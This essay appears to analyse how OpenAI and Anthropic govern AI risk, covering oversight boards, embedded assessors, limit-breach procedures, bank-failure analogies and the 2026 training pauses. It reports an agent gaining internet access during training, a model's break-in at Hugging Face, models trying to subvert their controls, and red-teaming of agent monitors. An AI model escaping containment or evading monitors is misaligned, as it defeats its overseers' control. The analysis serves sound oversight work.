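When OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would become independent, it named Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as chair. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the Preparedness Framework does not guarantee that the directors will hear about rejected advice before a release. For example, if the advisers recommend a delay on Friday and the chief executive releases the model on Monday, a committee that meets on Thursday can only ask for the model to be withdrawn.

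The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees severe risks for EU purposes. OpenAI also lists the people who may propose changes to that document, among them the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The list contains no chief risk officer and no head of internal audit. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, but its own legal department decides what the review should consider. (The published document is a summary, so the full version may assign more of these jobs.)

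Anthropic relies more on a single official. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out its policy on catastrophic risk and must ensure that the work gets sufficient resources. Because of that duty, the officer comes closer than anyone else at either company to being responsible for dividing effort, though only for catastrophic harms. Jared Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer when he took the job in 2024, so he was both running research and challenging it. The EU Code now tells signatories to avoid that combination.

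Anthropic is stronger at board level. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic says the Trust approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Needing the Trust's approval gives reviewers less reason to please the chief executive.

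The company also commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The review can show that staff finished their tests on time and filed the right reports, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could pass every year while its models became more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This may catch errors, but it is not an independent audit, because Claude is Anthropic's own product.

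### Outsiders with a desk

Embedded assessors are the newest part of the system. They work inside a developer's offices and can see material that outside testers can't, such as training data and the records of internal monitors. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the visit revealed several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about.

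OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out their tasks. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose its own priorities there. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

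Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. That makes it more of an adviser than an auditor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests the same by comparing its role to contract work.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the best reporting line, because Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It will check whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, and it takes no fee. But the pilot lasts only six weeks, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's.

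Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Because of this rule, an engineer with a serious worry might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

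It also matters who chooses what assessors examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published the four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. Time for repairs is reasonable when a report could help a hacker, but a company that picks the topics can leave out those it would rather avoid. The current assessments concern models during training and internal use, so they don't cover how many scam messages get past the filters or whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

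Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company's own governance failed. These proposals would answer one of Schuett's objections to outside auditors, that they see only a snapshot. A common scale would also help readers judge how much an audit proves. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, has proposed four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

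Embedded assessors still can't replace an internal auditor. Their contracts end, and the company can decline to renew them.

### One officer for all the harms

Another gap is that bias, misuse and loss of control often belong to separate teams with separate advisers, and nobody below the chief executive has the job of comparing them. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the rules for users, watch for everyday misuse and act against offenders, while the Safety Advisory Group dealt with risk levels and thresholds. Anthropic similarly separates its Usage Policy from its policy on catastrophic risk.

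Separate advisers make sense up to a point, because a person who understands viruses may know nothing about employment law, but they can end up competing for the same staff. Suppose the imaginary developer can hire one more engineer. The bias advisers want the engineer to work on the hiring product, the misuse advisers want help with the filter, and the advisers on loss of control want a better monitor. All three recommendations are sensible, but nobody compares them until they reach the chief executive, who must also consider a release date and a sales target.

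A chief risk officer responsible for all three harms could compare the requests first. A committee with an expert on each harm would advise the officer, and someone who controls the computing budget should attend because approved projects need computing resources. One person should still sign the recommendation, so that a disappointed team knows who is responsible for it and committee members cannot blame one another.

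The officer should not run a product or a research group, and no one should be able to dismiss or demote the officer without the board's agreement. If the chief executive rejects the officer's advice on a release, the board should receive both opinions before the release.

Each quarter, and before every major release, the officer would send the board a single page. With the plan from the previous section, it might look like this:

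| | Bias | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the hiring product | Head of account enforcement | Head of security |
| Limit for the coming year | 50 points of harm | 100 points of harm | 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe |
| Estimate after safeguards | 50 points | 85 points | 1 in 20,000 |
| Share of direct effort | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Harm that another engineer would remove | 20 points | 22 points | 5 points, plus 4 from misuse |
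| Biggest doubt | Too few tests on small groups | A new way past the filter | Alerts may come too late |

The directors could learn several things from this page that they would probably miss in three separate reports. One more engineer would remove the most harm by working on the filter, though only slightly more than by working on the hiring product. Harm from bias is already at its limit, while harm from misuse is 15 points below its own. A cautious director might therefore move the spare five units of work from the filter to the hiring product. Harm from misuse would then rise to 100 points and harm from bias would fall to about 38. Total harm would be slightly higher, but job applicants would have some protection against an error in the tests.

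A single officer could also make things worse. Someone who has spent a career on biological weapons may treat every other harm as a distraction, and someone from a consumer business may do the reverse. With three separate teams, each harm has an advocate. The committee's experts should therefore be able to record a dissent in their own words, and the board's caps and floors should also apply to the officer.

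The page is also only as reliable as the figures on it. After OpenAI promised one safety team a fifth of its secured computing power, an internal auditor with access to the computing logs could have told the directors within a month how much the team was getting.

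## What happens when a limit is reached

In week five, the imaginary developer's fraud team estimates that 1,040 scam messages got past the filter in the past month, which is over the limit of 1,000. The head of account enforcement thinks the excess is temporary, the head of product has promised customers the bulk-sending feature, and the chief risk officer is on a long flight. If nobody has settled beforehand who decides and by when, the feature will probably stay on.

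### From a warning to a decision

A limit needs a short written procedure. The imaginary developer might use these two:

| | Scam messages past the filter | Agents working unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Warning level | 700 a month | One failed attempt to get round a restriction |
| Limit | 1,000 a month | One successful attempt |
| Who decides | Head of account enforcement, or a named deputy | Engineer on duty |
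| Deadline | Three working days | 30 minutes |
| If nobody decides in time | Bulk sending goes off | The agents stop |
| Permitted responses | Stop, restrict, add safeguards, or accept with written reasons | Stop or restrict, then add safeguards |
| Who may change the limit | The board | The board |

The deadlines differ because a scam filter that is slightly too weak for three days lets through slightly more scams than usual, while an AI agent outside its developer's control could cause irreversible harm in the same time.

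Accepting a breach is sometimes reasonable. Chance alone can move a monthly count near 1,000 up or down by 60, so a count of 1,040 may not mean anything has changed. If the count stays above 1,000 for three months in a row, chance is no longer a good explanation. The chief risk officer or a deputy should have to sign any acceptance, give the reasons and set an expiry date. No manager may accept a breach of the limit for the agents.

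The row for what happens if nobody decides is easy to leave out, but it matters most during a serious incident. The 30-minute rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is one such default. If the on-call teams are still arguing about a serious alert after 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work.

OpenAI's rule for releases is less specific. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. The public document sets no deadline for the decision.

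### Four banks that had limits

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, set a limit on the amount it was prepared to lose in a year, which it called its risk appetite. The limit had little effect because the people who wanted the bank to grow could also raise it. From 2006 Lehman put more of its own money into commercial property, company stakes and loans for takeovers. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that Lehman raised the limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for its 2007 financial year, then to $3.5 billion, and to $4 billion for 2008. The limit grew by almost three-quarters, while shareholders' capital grew by less than a fifth. Even so, the bank was over its limit for months from the summer of 2007, at times by more than $500 million. Its stress tests left out many of its riskiest investments. Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September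 2008 with debts of about $613 billion. Valukas regarded the decisions to exceed the limits as business judgements and found no good grounds for suing the executives over them.

JPMorgan Chase changed how it measured risk after exceeding a limit in 2012, and went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. In January of that year, the bank's Chief Investment Office, whose London traders held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit on value at risk for four days running. Executives raised the limit to $140 million for a few days. The bank then began using a new model, and the office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million without a matching cut in its positions. A US Senate subcommittee reported these figures in 2013 and counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012.

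Part of the fall in measured risk came from a spreadsheet error. According to JPMorgan's own 2013 report, the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate goes from 10 to 12, the correct result is 2/11, or about 18%, but the spreadsheet would give 2/22, or about 9%. Staff had begun work on the model before the breach and may have believed in it, but after the breach they had a reason to hurry and little incentive to ask why measured risk had halved. By another measure, the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the actual loss, but the office's senior risk manager thought that figure was garbage.

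Risk staff at Credit Suisse saw a client exceed its limit and discussed the breaches for months. The client, Archegos, was a private investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a small number of shares. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's directors in 2021, found that in 2020 the potential exposure to Archegos reached more than ten times its $20 million limit. In February 2021 the bank proposed terms that would have required more collateral, but Archegos kept putting off the conversation. In the two weeks before Archegos defaulted that March, Credit Suisse paid it about $2.4 billion, mostly gains on its swaps that the bank might have tried to keep as collateral. The bank lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in less than $20 million in revenue in 2020. The investigators found no fraud, but they did find that people at the bank had not treated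 the breaches as urgent. A deadline with a default action might have helped more here than at any of the other three banks.

Silicon Valley Bank held long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the bank changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which eliminated the breach even though the bank still held the bonds.

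Changing this assumption alone can bring a bank back within its limit. Consider a bank with €100 million in bonds, €90 million in deposits and €10 million in capital, whose limit is that a two-point rise in interest rates may cost at most 30% of capital. The bonds would lose about €10 million. If the bank assumes depositors will leave their money at the old low rate for two years, it saves about €3.6 million, so the net loss is 64% of capital, more than twice the limit. If it assumes they will stay for four years, it saves about €7.2 million and the net loss is 28%, which is within the limit.

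Silicon Valley Bank's assumption was especially hard to defend because customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly, as they did in 2022. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it. Its chief risk officer left the job that April, and a successor did not start until around the end of the year. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after.

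An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake with a catastrophic risk. Suppose, as estimated earlier, that 100 people a year will seriously try to get a model's help with a biological attack, and that the filter lets 1% of them through. If a new model gives a person who gets past the filter a one-in-500 chance of success, the yearly risk is one in 500, twice the developer's tolerance. Someone then suggests that 50 attempts a year is a more realistic estimate. The estimated risk drops to one in 1,000 and the release goes ahead, even though neither the model nor the filter has been made safer.

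That is harder to catch than the breaches at Lehman or Credit Suisse, which anyone could see by comparing two numbers. It is also more tempting for a developer than for a bank, because nobody has a record of past biological attacks that could show the new estimate is wrong.

### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models in the second half of 2026, for quite different reasons.

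| Action | Trigger | Did an earlier rule require it? | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses Astra activities without stricter controls (announced 7 August) | Tests could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability | Yes, in substance | The new controls are in place |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Only in part | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
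| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | An agent gained internet access during training | No published limit, but a safety assumption had failed | A verified repair and further attack testing |
| Anthropic delays initial training of its next model from November to January | No particular incident | No | Enough progress on safety, in the company's judgement |

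The clearest example of a developer applying a rule set in advance is OpenAI's pause of 7 August. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards during development if a model under development reaches the Critical threshold, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and announced the next day that it was pausing Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof, which is how a warning level should work.

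The rule covered much less of the trouble that summer than this suggests. Astra had nothing to do with the break-in at Hugging Face. The model responsible was not monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to the company's chief scientist, whom Constantin cites. A capability threshold offers no protection if the company misjudges the capability. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, and then reviewed the workloads individually. The company then chose to pause training for two weeks, a length that no published threshold had set.

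The September pause began when an assumption in OpenAI's safety case for its training failed. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September an agent gained access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused the rest until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Of the four examples, this is probably the best for other developers to follow, because it doesn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The company writes down the conditions that must hold for the work to be safe and stops if one of them turns out to be false.

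Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that a framework is still in preparation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but the total response time also depends on how quickly someone decides to give that order.

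Anthropic's delay had no trigger of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said the delay would last longer if he and his colleagues were not satisfied by January. In August, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

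Anthropic deserves credit for slowing down before anything had gone wrong. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company delayed training without a rule, so it can also resume without following one. Outsiders will have no way to tell in January whether it has met its own condition, because "satisfied" has no measurable definition.

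Anthropic introduced one real rule at the same time: it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes the wait as experimental and adds that the company wants a legal restriction of up to 90 days. A fixed wait applies even when everybody is confident, which is when a discretionary pause is least likely. For the imaginary developer's ten engineers, 14 days is 25 units of work, which is enough to test a model properly, but only if someone has planned the tests.

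### From "Critical" to release in two days

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This would confuse anyone who took "Critical" to mean a limit that a model must not cross.

Critical is a capability threshold, so OpenAI may release the model once it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. The events therefore happened in the proper order. The two days are misleading because work on the safeguards had been going on for weeks.

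The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". On OpenAI's tests with known tricks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. The improvement is large, but an attacker can keep trying, as with xAI's old limit of one answer in 20. At least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. The real chance is lower, because the attacker would also have to get past separate filters and avoid losing the account. OpenAI has not published what chance of success it would have considered too high. In another set of tests, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems to get out of a hard task, whereas its predecessor tried in 56% of comparable runs without the usual safeguards.

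OpenAI also restricted the product, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Of the permitted responses, the company thus chose to restrict the product and add safeguards, and it accepted the remaining risk.

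The people who decided what was sufficient had a strong interest in the answer. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). This is a good reason to want a number fixed before the tests, though it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to put certain safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of ability, and implied that it would pause if it couldn't. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this with a policy that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Many of the most demanding safeguards became industry recommendations.

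Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. More powerful models had also appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to put some later safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

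These rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones may set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but a company that simply wanted to keep up would make the same argument, and the argument gets stronger the more reckless other developers are.

The most useful outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, give their own views and not the centre's. Their first impression was "rather negative", mainly because they think ending the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports and public goals that came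 with it.

Williams and Freund became more positive on a closer look. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on overall risk, which also cover some models it uses only internally. The old commitment had also been weaker than it seemed. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote. Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and some therefore lost trust in its newer promises. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor.

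That is partly persuasive, but a promise that a company wouldn't keep still has one use, because breaking it is embarrassing. As they acknowledge, a report that admits to unacceptable risk and then defends the release will cause less alarm than a pause would.

They also describe a perverse incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Reaching a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Silicon Valley Bank faced similar pressure, since an accurate model would have forced it to change its business. Harsher consequences create a stronger temptation to adjust the measurement. A warning level with a mild response helps because staff can report a worrying result without shutting down the company's main project.

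### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

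These conditions are better than none, and the public announcement is particularly valuable. But how far a company can lower its safeguards depends on the least careful company in the market. If OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stops 50%, OpenAI could weaken its filter to 60% and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it may not, because once one model will help anybody who asks, a second weak filter adds little risk.

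Anthropic has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If the company has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the costs are comparable. If every company had only this clause, the industry would drift towards the best affordable safeguards, whereas if every company had only OpenAI's, safeguards would weaken, though slowly if companies took the conditions seriously. A risk appetite statement could sensibly include Anthropic's clause for every harm and leave out OpenAI's for catastrophes.

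### Telling a revision from an evasion

Limits have to change because the first estimate of a new risk is usually poor, and a company that could never correct it would soon be following a rule that nobody believed. JPMorgan's old model might have overstated some risks, and some of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits probably were more stable than it had assumed. Directors need a way to tell whether a proposed change corrects an error or evades the limit, even when the release date is approaching and everyone's arguments sound reasonable.

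The simplest check is to run the old and new methods side by side and show the directors both results. JPMorgan's directors would have seen $132 million and $66 million for the same positions, and somebody might have asked why the figures differed. The imaginary developer's directors would see one in 500 and one in 1,000, with a note that the whole change came from halving the expected number of attackers.

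They should then ask what evidence supports the change and when it became available. A new survey of criminal forums that came out in March is a good reason to change an estimate in April. If the survey had been available for two years and nobody mentioned it until the model failed, the failure is more likely to be why the estimate changed. At Silicon Valley Bank, the evidence at the time supported a revision in the opposite direction.

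A log of past revisions also helps. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower the measured risk, at least nine out of ten would lower it only about 1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because safeguards improve and real risks sometimes fall, but a developer whose corrections nearly always make the next release easier to justify should have to explain why.

The strictest test of a company's motive for revising a limit is whether it will apply the new limit only from the next release onward. Waiting does little harm if the team wants a better estimate, but it defeats the purpose if the team wants to get the current model out. Revisions that tighten a limit should be able to apply immediately.

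Changes to a framework are easier to check when the developer publishes them. OpenAI promises to present material changes to its governance framework to the relevant boards and to publish them in a changelog, with its justification, within 30 days of the update. It should publish any change that permits a release before that release, because otherwise the model could be in use for a month before anyone outside the company knew the rule had changed.

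Anthropic's February revision does fairly well on these tests. The company announced it openly, named the commitments it was weakening, and did not claim that any risk had fallen. It acted before its models had clearly passed the later thresholds, although it admitted that for some thresholds this was already uncertain. The resemblance to Silicon Valley Bank is therefore weak. The comparison with Lehman is more uncomfortable, because Lehman also loosened a constraint that would have kept it from growing as fast as its competitors. Unlike Lehman, Anthropic offers a reason why the public, and not only its shareholders, might be better off. Whether that reason is good depends on how much safety research Anthropic does with the competitive position it keeps, which is another argument for publishing how it divides its effort.

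OpenAI announced a plan to rewrite the Preparedness Framework in the same month that Astra came close to the Critical level. The timing is less suspicious because OpenAI rated Astra against the existing thresholds and described an approach that builds on the framework and extends its safeguards across training. It would become suspicious again if the new version sets a higher bar for "Critical".

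### Whom an emergency takes staff from

When a developer breaches a limit on catastrophic harm, the obvious response is to move staff onto that risk, and the most readily available people with the right skills may be working on bias or fraud. Critics have long complained that work on catastrophic risks crowds out work on present harms, and moving these people would have the same effect, though for a few weeks rather than years.

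The best available evidence suggests that a developer can staff safety work from the teams whose main job is to make its models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects during the delay. A pause in training frees these engineers to fix the problem, whereas a developer that tries to continue at full speed has to find them elsewhere.

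OpenAI's account of August is less clear. The company says that tightening security took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, and that safety and alignment workloads moved to the new, more secure environments first. Many other workloads were still waiting. The company doesn't say whether tests for unfair treatment of job applicants counted as safety work or had to wait. Without staffing figures from either company, outsiders can't rule out that some of the people working on bias or everyday fraud were reassigned too.

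An emergency can also affect frequent harms even if no staff are reassigned. A company that tightens its filters in a hurry should expect more wrongful refusals and keep counting them.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. The same idea would protect work on frequent harms. The imaginary developer needs 14 units of work on bias to bring the expected harm down to its limit of 50 points. If responding to an escaped agent takes five of those units, the harm rises to about 64 points, so an emergency in one column of the board's page causes a breach in another. The chief risk officer should treat the transfer as a breach from the moment it is proposed, with a named approver and a date for the engineers' return. Alternatively, the release can wait two working days while the whole team makes up the five units.
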